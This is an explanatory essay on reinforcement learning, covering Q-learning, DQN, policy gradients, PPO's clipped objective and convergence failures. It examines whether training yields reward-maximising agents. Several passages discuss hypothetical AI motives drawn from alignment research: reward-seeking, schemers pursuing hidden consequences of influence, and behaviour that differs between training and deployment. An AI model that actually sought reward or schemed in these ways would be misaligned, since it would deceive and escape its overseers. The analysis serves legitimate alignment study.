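# Deep Q-learning, policy gradients and whether training finds the reward-maximising policy

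## Reinforcement learning and the claim that training finds the best policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. A programmer supplies a rule for assigning reward, the system acts, and an algorithm adjusts the system based on the reward that followed. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Atari games and Go, and AI companies now use it to train language models. Textbooks define the goal as finding the behaviour that brings in the most reward on average. Whether training achieves this goal depends on the algorithm. This matters for the study of AI risk because some prominent arguments rest on the assumption that training drives a system towards the behaviour with the highest possible reward.

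### A corridor with two exits

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. A vertical corridor has three cells (top, middle and bottom) and an exit at each end. The learning system, called the agent, occupies one cell at a time and has two actions, up and down. Leaving through the lower exit brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0. Each run, called an episode, ends when the agent goes through either exit.

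The agent's state is the cell it occupies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go down" is a policy, and so is "toss a fair coin in every cell". The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, an agent that starts in the top cell and always goes down collects its reward on the third move, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The same policy earns 0.9 from the middle cell and 1 from the bottom cell. Where chance plays a part, we compare policies by their expected return, which is the average over many episodes. From the middle cell, tossing a coin in every cell gives an expected return of about 0.38, well below the 0.9 from always going down.

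The designer's choice of discount factor affects which moves are best for the agent. With a factor of 0, only the last move before the lower exit has any value, so the agent has no basis for choosing between moves in the other cells. With a factor of 1, going up from the middle cell is worth as much as going down, because the agent can always turn round later without losing any reward. With a factor of 0.9, the shortest route has the highest value.

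An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent goes down at every later step, the action values in the corridor are these:

| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Bottom | 0.81 | 1 |

Going up from the top cell ends the episode with no reward. Going up from the middle or the bottom wastes two moves, one up and one back. In every row "down" has the larger number, so no policy does better than "always go down".

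### What the two families of method store

A value-based method stores estimates of action values, which for the corridor are the six numbers in the table. It keeps no separate record of how to behave. Instead, it looks up the row for the current state and takes the action with the highest estimate. During training it also needs to try actions that look inferior. It usually does this through epsilon-greedy exploration, taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with a small probability, epsilon. The best-known value-based method that uses a neural network is the deep Q-network (DQN), which became famous for beating human players at various Atari games. Its network takes in the screen and outputs one estimate for each action. An agent can behave well even if its estimates are inaccurate. For example, the agent in the corridor would still go down if every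 number in the table were half its true value.

A policy-gradient method stores the policy itself, as the parameters of a function that turns a state into action probabilities. Typically, a neural network gives each action a score, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2 for "down" and 0 for "up" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The agent draws its action at random with those probabilities, so it keeps exploring as long as they stay away from 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters along an estimate of the gradient of expected return, which is the direction in which a small change raises expected return fastest. REINFORCE is the classical example. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a later, actor-critic method, which means it also learns a value function and uses it to judge how well each action turned out.

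These families differ in the data they can use. On-policy learning uses data from the current policy, while off-policy learning uses data from another policy, such as an older version of the same agent or a human demonstrator. Basic REINFORCE is on-policy because it estimates the gradient by averaging over the current policy's episodes. Q-learning, the procedure inside DQN, is off-policy because it can learn about the best action in a state from another policy's episodes.

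REINFORCE and Q-learning also differ in how they estimate what an action is worth. REINFORCE waits until the end of the episode and uses the return the agent received. Q-learning updates during the episode, moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. That value is itself an estimate, and updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. Murphy traces the process through the corridor, with all six estimates starting at zero. At the end of the first episode, the agent happens to step down from the bottom cell, receives 1, and records 1 for that move. In the second episode, it steps down from the middle cell and receives no reward, but the next cell now has an estimate of 1, so it records 0.9. In the third episode, the top cell gets 0.81 in the same way. The estimates spread back one cell per episode,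 so the agent can learn what the top cell is worth without needing to see a whole successful run from the top.

A table can hold values for three cells, but Atari has far too many possible screens for a table to be practical. Function approximation represents values or policies with fewer parameters than there are states. Changing one entry in a table leaves the rest unchanged, but correcting a network's estimate for one screen also shifts its estimates for others, including screens that the agent has not visited for a long time. Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail" because, with bootstrapping, each update changes the estimates that the next update uses as targets.

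DQN has two components that make this manageable. A replay buffer stores past experience, and DQN samples its training data from the buffer at random so that one stretch of play does not dominate the updates. Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro explain in *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* that the buffer holds experience from a mixture of past policies that differ from the current one, which makes the learning off-policy. The second component, a target network, is an older copy of the Q-network that DQN uses to compute its targets. DQN refreshes this copy only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes.

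### The claim in four steps

People who discuss AI risk often argue that because reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise reward, a sufficiently well-trained system will be a reward maximiser. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes reinforcement learning as a method in which an AI is "trained to maximize its expectation of discounted future rewards", and names reward maximisation and imitation of humans as the two main ways dangerous goals could arise. The paper acknowledges that training almost always yields only approximate solutions, but adds that more resources bring better ones, which suggests that systems should get closer to the optimum as they grow.

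The one-sentence version runs together four claims that call for different evidence:

1. Each training update pushes the policy towards higher expected return.
2. Repeated updates take the policy to the global reward optimum, or close to it.
3. The policy that training finds there pursues reward as a goal.
4. The system goes on pursuing reward outside training.

The global reward optimum in step 2 is the policy with the highest expected return among all available policies, not just those close to the current one. Step 3 concerns a reward-seeking agent, meaning a trained system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, as distinct from a system whose habits were shaped by reward.

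Step 1 is disputed for some algorithms, although it sounds like a definition of reinforcement learning. In a 2022 online exchange about whether trained agents optimise reward, the alignment researcher Alex Turner replied that the usual picture of training, as movement along an estimated gradient of reward, fits "vanilla PG but not DQN", where PG stands for policy gradient.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, for the same reason that a walker who always heads uphill may end on a foothill. Step 3 does not follow from step 2 either, as the corridor shows. The list "top: down, middle: down, bottom: down" is the global reward optimum of that environment, but nothing in it represents reward, and it would still send the agent down if someone moved the reward to the upper exit. A list of three entries may well be too simple to have goals, and a capable system in a varied environment may well need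 something more like a purpose, but that leaves open which purpose. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that rival accounts of what powerful AIs will want (reward itself, a bundle of context-dependent habits, some almost arbitrary long-term goal) share one justification, which is that an AI with any of these motives would behave in a way that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts the candidates into families. Fitness-seekers aim at having influence through deployment, or at something close to it in the causal chain; schemers want some further consequence of that influence; and in a third family a patchwork of other motives adds up to the same behaviour. If AIs from all these families would earn the maximum reward, then knowing that an AI earns it does not tell us which motives it has.

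The move from step 3 to step 4 also has a gap. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For example, an agent that goes down because it seeks reward and one that goes down out of habit will behave differently as soon as the reward moves.

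The dependence also fails in the other direction, because an agent could seek reward and be rather bad at getting it. Evidence that training stops far short of the global optimum therefore counts against step 2 without settling step 3. But it does weaken any argument that needs great competence as well as the wrong goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make such an argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to bring about catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the right limit on capability even yields valuable results.

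Proofs and experiments bear mainly on steps 1 and 2. Researchers can calculate or measure expected return, but they have to infer a motive from behaviour that several motives would produce.

### Global optimum, local optimum and fixed point

"Training has converged" can mean several things, and step 2 requires only one of them. One useful measure is regret, which Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) define in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* as the highest expected return that any setting of the policy's parameters can reach, minus the expected return of the current setting. Regret is zero at the global reward optimum. Because the definition compares only settings of the same network, a small network with zero regret may still have a poor policy.

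A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a distant policy does better. A change to the corridor produces one. Let the upper exit pay 0.5 while the lower exit still pays 1, start every episode in the middle cell, and give the policy a single adjustable number *p*, the probability of going down, which applies in every cell. Two moves down in a row win the larger prize, two moves up win the smaller one, and one of each puts the agent back in the middle two steps later. The expected return works out as

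J(*p*) = 0.9 × (*p*² + 0.5(1 − *p*)²) / (1 − 1.62 *p*(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 1 this equals 0.9, the global optimum. At *p* = 0, where the agent always goes up, it equals 0.45. As *p* increases from 0, it first falls to about 0.435 near *p* = 0.15 and then rises. An algorithm that follows the exact gradient from *p* = 0.1 will therefore move to *p* = 0 and stay there, where the return is half the optimum. Step 2 fails here even though step 1 holds, since every update raised expected return.

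The bottom of that dip is instructive too. The gradient there is zero, although the policy is worse than its neighbours on both sides. Mathematicians call any point with zero gradient a stationary point, and the Harvard lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods* warn that gradient methods may find only such points when the objective is non-convex, as it commonly is in reinforcement learning. (A convex problem, roughly, has a single valley or a single hill, so that following the slope leads to the best point.)

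A fixed point of an update rule is a set of numbers that the rule leaves unchanged. It is the natural stopping point for value-based methods, but it means that the estimates are consistent with each other and relates to return only indirectly. In the altered corridor, the cells are worth 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, from top to bottom, to an agent that always goes up. Each value equals the reward for the next move plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell, so a rule that evaluates this policy leaves the values unchanged. They are correct even though the policy is bad. Q-learning avoids this particular problem because its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value instead of the policy's own action. In a table, only the optimal action values are consistent with that target, so the fixed point and the global optimum coincide. This is no longer guaranteed when a network replaces the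 table.

A policy may also stop changing only because the agent hasn't tried the alternatives. Suppose that Q-learning runs in the altered corridor with no exploration, and the agent happens to go up in the first two episodes. The table then holds 0.45 for going up from the middle cell and 0 for going down, so the agent always goes up from then on. The true value of going down is 0.9, but the agent never tries it and so never corrects the estimate. A single random move through the lower exit would start to correct it.

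Such pauses can also be temporary. Elliott and colleagues used a policy-gradient method to train an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a uniformly random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then learned to head straight for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and only later went directly to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each transition. The return levelled off during the second phase, so an observer might have concluded then that training was over.

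### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs give the most certainty but apply to the narrowest range of cases. A convergence theorem holds whenever its assumptions are met, for example that values are stored in a table and that every state-action pair is visited infinitely often. It does not apply to a network that meets none of these assumptions.

In a constructed environment such as a corridor or a small grid, a researcher can calculate the global optimum exactly and check whether an algorithm reaches it. One clear failure refutes the claim that the algorithm always succeeds, but it does not show how often such failures occur in environments that nobody designed to produce them.

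With deep networks on harder tasks, the optimum is usually unknown, so experimenters compare runs with one another, which can still provide evidence about step 2. Obando-Ceron and colleagues took QR-DQN, a descendant of DQN, and cut the number of stored experiences in each update from the standard 32 to 8. Scores improved significantly on 38 of 60 Atari games, and the average improvement across all 60 was 98.25%. In longer runs on 20 games, agents with larger batches tended to level off while agents with smaller ones kept improving. On the games where smaller batches did better, the standard agents had stopped well below what the same kind of network could reach. The comparison doesn't establish how far the better agents were from the optimum.

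Large language models are the closest of the systems studied to those that the risk arguments concern, and observations of them are the main source of evidence on steps 3 and 4. These observations are also the hardest to interpret, because nobody can compute the best possible return for such a model and outsiders often do not know what the reward was. The model also has habits and concepts from earlier training on text, so a given behaviour may have little to do with reward.

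## What each update optimises

Step 1 of the argument was that each training update pushes the policy towards higher expected return. We can check this by writing down each update and seeing which quantity it improves.

### Q-learning and the DQN loss

Q-learning rests on a fact about the action values of the best policy, which researchers call the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the expected reward for taking it plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Estimates usually violate this equation during training, and each update corrects part of the violation. Suppose that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. The algorithm then computes

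target = *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

TD error = target − Q(*s*, *a*)

new Q(*s*, *a*) = old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × TD error

Here γ is the discount factor, α is a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The TD (temporal difference) error is the gap between the bootstrapped target and the current estimate. If the action ends the episode, the target is *r*.

Take a transition where the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best estimate in the next state is 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the TD error is 3.5. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.35 = 2.35. If the agent repeats the transition while the next state's estimates stay the same, the estimate rises to 2.665, and each further repeat closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 5.5.

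Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network whose parameters we can call θ. Their DQN adjusts θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = average of (*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*; θ_old) − Q(*s*, *a*; θ))²

over transitions drawn from the replay buffer. The symbol θ_old stands for an earlier setting of the parameters. In later versions of DQN it belongs to the target network, as *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* (2018) describes.

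This loss contains one reward and two estimates, but not the episode's return. In the Atari experiments, even the reward differed from the game's score. Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training, so that one step size would work for all the games. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. With these rewards, an agent with perfect value estimates would choose to hit two targets worth 10 points each over one worth 1,000.

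### An update that follows half a gradient

A true gradient of the squared TD error would take account of both places where the parameters enter, the estimate and the target. The DQN update differentiates only the estimate:

θ ← θ + α × TD error × ∇Q(*s*, *a*; θ)

The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call such rules semi-gradient methods because they include only part of the gradient (the passage appears in course material from McGill University, 2022).

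Including the missing part can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the network has a single parameter *w*, the current estimate is 2*w* and the best next estimate is 5*w*. At *w* = 1 this is the transition above, with a TD error of 3.5. The semi-gradient step adds 0.1 × 3.5 × 2 = 0.7, so *w* becomes 1.7 and the estimate rises to 3.4. But the next state's estimate also rises, to 8.5, so the new target is 8.65 and the gap widens to 5.25. A step on the full gradient of half the squared error would lower *w* to 0.125 and shrink the gap to about 1.3. It would do this mainly by lowering the estimate for the next state, which this transition gave no evidence about, so it isn't clearly an improvement.

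A target network keeps the target from moving with every update. It holds the target at 5.5, so the same step narrows the gap to 2.1. Between refreshes of the target network, DQN therefore descends a fixed loss on the data in its buffer. Each refresh changes the targets and hence the loss, so Mnih and colleagues describe training as minimising "a sequence of loss functions".

Q-learning's sequence of updates generally does not follow the gradient of any single loss. If two updates are the slopes of one smooth function, the effect of the first parameter on the second update must equal the effect of the second parameter on the first update, because the order of differentiation does not matter. In the corridor with one reward, let *x* be the estimate for going down from the middle cell and *y* the estimate for going down from the bottom cell, and suppose that *y* is the larger of the bottom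 cell's two estimates. The updates are proportional to 0.9*y* − *x* and 1 − *y*. Raising *y* by 1 raises the first by 0.9, but raising *x* leaves the second unchanged, so no smooth function has these two slopes.

Q-learning still solves the corridor, so an algorithm can work without a fixed loss. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) makes the same point about TD(0), the simplest bootstrapping method for evaluating a fixed policy. TD(0)'s average update is not generally the gradient of any function, yet it converges under standard conditions when the estimates are linear in the parameters. Q-learning lacks gradient descent's guarantee that small enough steps reduce a fixed loss, and with neural networks its estimates can diverge.

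The one-parameter example also shows that the term "TD error" is ambiguous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two meanings that researchers have used interchangeably since the 1980s. The explicit TD error is the target minus the estimate. The implicit TD error is the change that the update makes in the estimate, divided by the step size. The two are equal in a table, where the estimate moved from 2 to 2.35 and the implicit error is therefore 0.35 / 0.1 = 3.5. With the estimate 2*w*, it moved from 2 to 3.4, so the implicit error is 14, four times the explicit one. Rojas and Lee prove that in linear models the ratio of implicit to explicit error is the squared length of the feature vector, here 2² = 4. They find no such formula for nonlinear networks.

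They measured the gap on two tasks, with four runs per setting. On a pendulum task, the gap was larger for a network with two hidden layers than for a linear model. On the Atari game Breakout, it was larger for a DQN with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million. In both tasks it shrank as learning settled. They attribute the larger gaps to nonlinearity, but the comparisons don't isolate that cause. The pendulum network, unlike the linear model, learned from batches, and the two Breakout networks had the same number of layers. The distinction matters most for algorithms that also use the TD error for a second purpose. One variant of Q-learning uses it to estimate the average reward per step. In Breakout, the explicit version could make that estimate diverge, while the implicit version reduced the instability.

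### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods start from expected return itself. The obstacle is that return depends on the environment, and the agent has no formula for the environment to differentiate. An identity about logarithms gets round this. Consider a single choice, in which the policy takes action *a* with probability π(*a*) and receives reward *r*(*a*). The expected reward is

J = Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*)

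and its gradient is Σ *r*(*a*) ∇π(*a*). The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(*a*) = ∇π(*a*) / π(*a*), so we can write π(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) in place of ∇π(*a*):

∇J = Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) = E[*r*(*a*) ∇log π(*a*)]

The right-hand side is an average, written E, over actions sampled from the policy. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by taking an action and multiplying the reward by the gradient of that action's log-probability. Baxter and Bartlett, in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), trace this technique to work on simulation in the 1960s.

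Whole episodes need one more step. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish on differentiation because they don't depend on θ. Since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it, each action needs crediting only with later ones. If G_t is the discounted return from step *t* onwards, the gradient of the discounted return is

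∇J = E[Σ γ^t G_t ∇log π(*a*_t | *s*_t)]

with the sum running over the steps of the episode. Replacing G_t by its average, the action value under the current policy, gives the policy-gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for policies with any differentiable form. The formula contains no derivative of the state frequencies, although changing the policy does change which states the agent visits. In the proof, that effect turns into the terms for later steps.

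REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies the formula directly. After each episode, it makes this change for every step:

θ ← θ + α γ^t G_t ∇log π(*a*_t | *s*_t)

On average, this moves the parameters along the gradient of expected return, so step 1 of the argument holds on average for small steps. A single update can easily move them in a direction that lowers expected return.

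For example, suppose a state has two actions, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0.8, and the policy gives each a separate softmax score starting at 0. Each action then has probability 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, drawing A raises its score by 0.05 and lowers B's by the same amount, while drawing B raises its score by 0.04 and lowers A's by the same amount. In this example, REINFORCE raises the score of whichever action the agent draws, and A's score rises by only 0.005 per draw on average because the two updates nearly cancel.

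The algorithm can remove most of this noise by subtracting a baseline from the return. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. With a baseline of 0.9, A counts as 0.1 better than expected and B as 0.1 worse, so drawing either action raises A's score by 0.005. In this example, the baseline removes all the noise and leaves the average update unchanged. A baseline never changes the average because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and they still sum to 0 when all are multiplied by the same number. Sutton and colleagues recommend the best available estimate of the state's value as the baseline. Subtracting the true state value from an action value gives the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

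### PPO's clipped objective

Because REINFORCE is on-policy, it has to discard its episodes after every update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes many gradient steps on each batch of data. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio between the action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. It multiplies this ratio by the action's estimated advantage and averages the results over the batch to get a surrogate for the change in return. The surrogate is accurate only while the two policies are similar, and maximising it without a constraint leads to excessively large policy updates.

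PPO therefore also computes a clipped version, in which the ratio cannot leave the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and takes the smaller of the two. With ε = 0.2, a value that the paper suggests, four cases are possible once the ratio has left the interval:

| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped version | Smaller value | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
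| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | pushes it up |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | pushes it down |

Once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was at the start of the batch, the clipped objective stops increasing with that action's probability. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and pushes it back. At the start of each batch, when every probability ratio is 1, the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one.

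Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result earned 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, below the random policy, because training went very badly on one task. So PPO optimises a cautious local stand-in for return. The full objective often also includes a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, and the policy's updates then optimise for randomness as well as return.

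### An example in which the two aims conflict

Now give the agent a single number for both actions. A still pays 1 and B pays 0.8, but a value-based learner must estimate them as *w* and 2*w*. If it sees both actions equally often, the squared error is

(*w* − 1)² + (2*w* − 0.8)²

which is smallest where 10*w* = 5.2, at *w* = 0.52. The estimates are then 0.52 for A and 1.04 for B, so the greedy choice is B, the worse action. Collecting the data in other proportions doesn't help. The best-fitting *w* changes but stays positive, and any positive *w* puts B ahead.

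A policy-gradient learner with the same restriction has softmax scores *t* and 2*t*. The probability of B is 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)), and the expected reward is

J(*t*) = 1 − 0.2 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The agent's expected reward always rises as *t* falls. It is 0.9 at *t* = 0 and about 0.99 at *t* = −3. Gradient ascent therefore sends *t* towards minus infinity from any starting point, and the agent ends up choosing A almost every time.

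The value-based learner could also have chosen A. At *w* = −1 the estimates are −1 and −2, so the greedy choice is A. But the squared error there is 11.84, compared with 0.288 at *w* = 0.52. A learner with too few parameters to get every value right may have to choose between low value error and high return.

Baxter and Bartlett published a related example with two states, where the reward is 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. One action leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so the agent should always take the first. The learner must estimate the value of state 1 as 2*w* and the value of state 2 as *w*. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values under the best policy are 6 and 7, but the best fit is *w* ≈ 4.33, which gives estimates of about 8.67 and 4.33. An agent that acts on these estimates will therefore favour state 1, even though the learner was observing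 the best policy the whole time and any negative *w* would have reproduced that policy. Baxter and Bartlett note that, more generally, the greedy policy from an approximate value function can be worse than the policy it replaces.

The conflict depends on the restriction. With a separate estimate for each action, least squares gives 1 and 0.8, and the greedy choice is A. Large networks are far less restricted than a single number, but Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) observe in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that Q-learning's estimates are very inaccurate in practice even when the method works. Good behaviour then depends on the ranking of the actions, which the loss encourages only indirectly. A small correction can also reverse that ranking. If two estimates are 1.00 and 0.99, raising the second by 0.02 changes the action that the agent always takes, whereas a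 small change to a softmax policy's parameters changes its probabilities only slightly. Sutton and colleagues cite such jumps as a key obstacle to proving that value-based methods converge.

### Where the contrast weakens

Most modern policy-gradient methods contain a value-based part. PPO usually estimates the advantage from TD errors of the form *r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*), where V is a learned estimate of a state's value. It trains V by least squares, with targets that normally include V's own estimates. Errors in V can bias the policy's updates away from the true gradient. Sutton and colleagues proved that a learned critic leaves the gradient exact if its form matches the policy's in a particular way and its fit has converged, but these conditions are hard to meet while the network is still learning.

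The two families can also coincide. Suppose the agent earns a bonus for keeping its policy random, with a weight called the temperature. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its action value divided by the temperature. A network of action values therefore also defines a policy, and "soft" Q-learning trains such a network, with a smoothed maximum in the target. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel substituted this policy into the squared-error loss and found that the gradient splits exactly into a policy gradient and the gradient of a squared error in the state's value. Actor-critic methods combine the same two parts. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that the second part is necessary because adding a constant to every action value in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so a policy gradient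 alone cannot determine that constant.

The equivalence holds only if the data are on-policy and the randomness bonus is present, and DQN meets neither condition. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) notes that ordinary Q-learning is the limit as the temperature falls to zero. The equivalence also determines the weight on the value error. At a typical temperature of 0.01, this weight is 200 times that in a standard actor-critic method, and Schulman, Chen and Abbeel found that this made learning unstable for both algorithms. After rescaling the gradients, they built a Q-learning method whose learning closely matched that of an actor-critic method on Atari games.

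The equivalence also doesn't remove the conflict between *w* and 2*w*. At a temperature of 1, the return including the bonus is highest at *w* = −0.2, where the agent takes A slightly more often than B. Soft Q-learning on its own data settles near *w* = 0.48, where it takes B, the worse action, about 62% of the time. At that point the policy-gradient part of its update, which pulls *w* down, balances the value-error part, which pulls it up. An actor-critic method would settle there too if it shared this one parameter between policy and values and weighted the two parts the same way.

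Programmers also commonly leave the factor γ^t out of the policy gradient. With a discount factor of 0.99, this factor would shrink the update for a decision at step 500 to less than 1% of the size it would have at the start. Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that all eight omitted the factor and only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out.

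They then proved that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two states. In the first, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The policy has a separate parameter for each state. They applied the symmetry test that Q-learning failed and found that the second parameter's effect on the first parameter's update is γ times the first parameter's effect on the second's update. The two effects are equal only when γ = 1, which means no discounting.

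The omission can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another of their examples, one parameter sets the probability of action 1 in every state. Always taking action 1 earns 1, then −2, then 100, and always taking action 2 earns −1, then 2, then −100. With a discount factor of 0, only immediate rewards count, so the true gradient of the discounted return depends only on the first decision and favours action 1. The omission makes the second decision count too. Its immediate rewards favour action 2 twice as strongly as the first decision's favour action 1, so the updates drive the agent towards always taking action 2, for a total of −99. Nota and Thomas chose a discount factor of 0 for simplicity, and say that long episodes allow similar examples at 0.99 or higher.

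Turner's remark that the gradient picture fits "vanilla PG but not DQN" is therefore right about REINFORCE as the theorem defines it, but only approximately right about much of the code in use. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the discount factor γ. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased estimate of the gradient of undiscounted return, with the bias vanishing when γ reaches 1. Methods that use this update also work well in practice, though Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question. Their theorem does not apply directly to PPO, whose surrogate for a single batch is an ordinary function with an ordinary gradient. But the surrogate changes with each new batch, much as DQN's loss changes with each refresh of its target network.

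## When Q-learning converges and when it diverges

Q-learning does not perform gradient descent on a fixed loss, so proofs of its convergence cannot rely on one. When the estimates are stored in a table, the Bellman equation can be used instead to prove that they approach the optimal action values from any starting table. Function approximation can break the key step in this proof, and the estimates may then grow without limit.

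### Why a table works

Let T be the operation that replaces every entry in a table Q with its expected target:

(TQ)(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

T leaves the table of optimal action values, Q_opt, unchanged, because those values satisfy the Bellman equation. Now suppose that no entry of Q is further than D from the matching entry of Q_opt. In any next state *s′*, let *b* be the action with the highest entry in Q. Then

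max Q(*s′*, *a′*) = Q(*s′*, *b*) ≤ Q_opt(*s′*, *b*) + D ≤ max Q_opt(*s′*, *a′*) + D

The same bound holds with the two tables swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most D. When we subtract Q_opt from TQ, the rewards cancel, which leaves γ times an average of differences that are each at most D. Applying T therefore shrinks the largest error to at most γD, which makes T a contraction. With a discount factor of 0.9, a largest error of 10 falls below 0.1 within 44 applications of T, but with a factor of 0.99 it can take 459.

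Q-learning can't apply T directly, because it doesn't know the expected targets. Instead, it moves one entry at a time towards a single sampled target. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table still converges to Q_opt with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. Tsitsiklis (1994) placed the result within stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy measurements.

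This guarantee is global. The starting table doesn't matter, there are no local optima to get stuck in, and an agent that acts greedily on Q_opt follows the best policy. But the theorem assumes exploration and doesn't provide a way to achieve it. Singh and colleagues point out that convergence proofs for off-policy methods need to specify less about how the agent explores, because these methods can separate exploration from control. The agent in the altered corridor that always went up violated the exploration assumption, and its estimates stayed wrong.

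An agent can also meet the condition in the limit but fall far short of it in any practical amount of training. If a reward lies behind 30 two-way choices and any wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, an agent that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in a billion attempts. Until it does, Q-learning has no reward to learn from.

### Two states that share a weight

Now let two states share a single weight *w*, so that the value estimates are *w* for the first state and 2*w* for the second. Each state has one action. The first state's action leads to the second state, the second state's action ends the episode, and every reward is 0. Both true values are therefore 0, and *w* = 0 represents them exactly.

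Suppose that the algorithm only ever updates the first state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update is

*w* ← *w* + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2*w* − *w*) = 1.08*w*

Starting from 10, the weight rises to 10.8, then to about 11.7, and reaches about 21.6 after ten updates. As in the earlier example with estimates 2*w* and 5*w*, each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. The weight keeps growing with any discount factor above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows the growth.

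The growth depends on bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data together, the combination that Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad. Hanna, in lecture slides for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses a version of this example with a discount factor of 0.99 and asks how removing each ingredient would repair it. In the version above, the repairs work as follows:

- **No bootstrapping.** The target is the return that actually followed, which is 0. Each update multiplies *w* by 0.9, so 10 falls to about 3.5 after ten updates.
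- **No function approximation.** The two states have separate entries, which start at 10 and 20. The first entry approaches 18 and stops, because updating it leaves the second unchanged. It is still wrong, but once the agent also updates the second state, both entries fall to 0.
- **No off-policy data.** The agent learns from whole episodes, so it updates both states equally often. The second state's target is 0, and its update multiplies *w* by 0.6. One episode therefore multiplies *w* by 1.08 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65.

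Whether the weight grows depends on how the updates are divided between the two states. In this version, it grows on average only if more than five sixths of the updates fall on the first state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) has a version in which the second state leads back to itself and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent following its policy would spend almost all its time in the second state, and learning would be stable. But the second state's target now includes its own estimate, so its updates pull the weight down only weakly, and the weight grows if even 4% of the updates fall on the first state.

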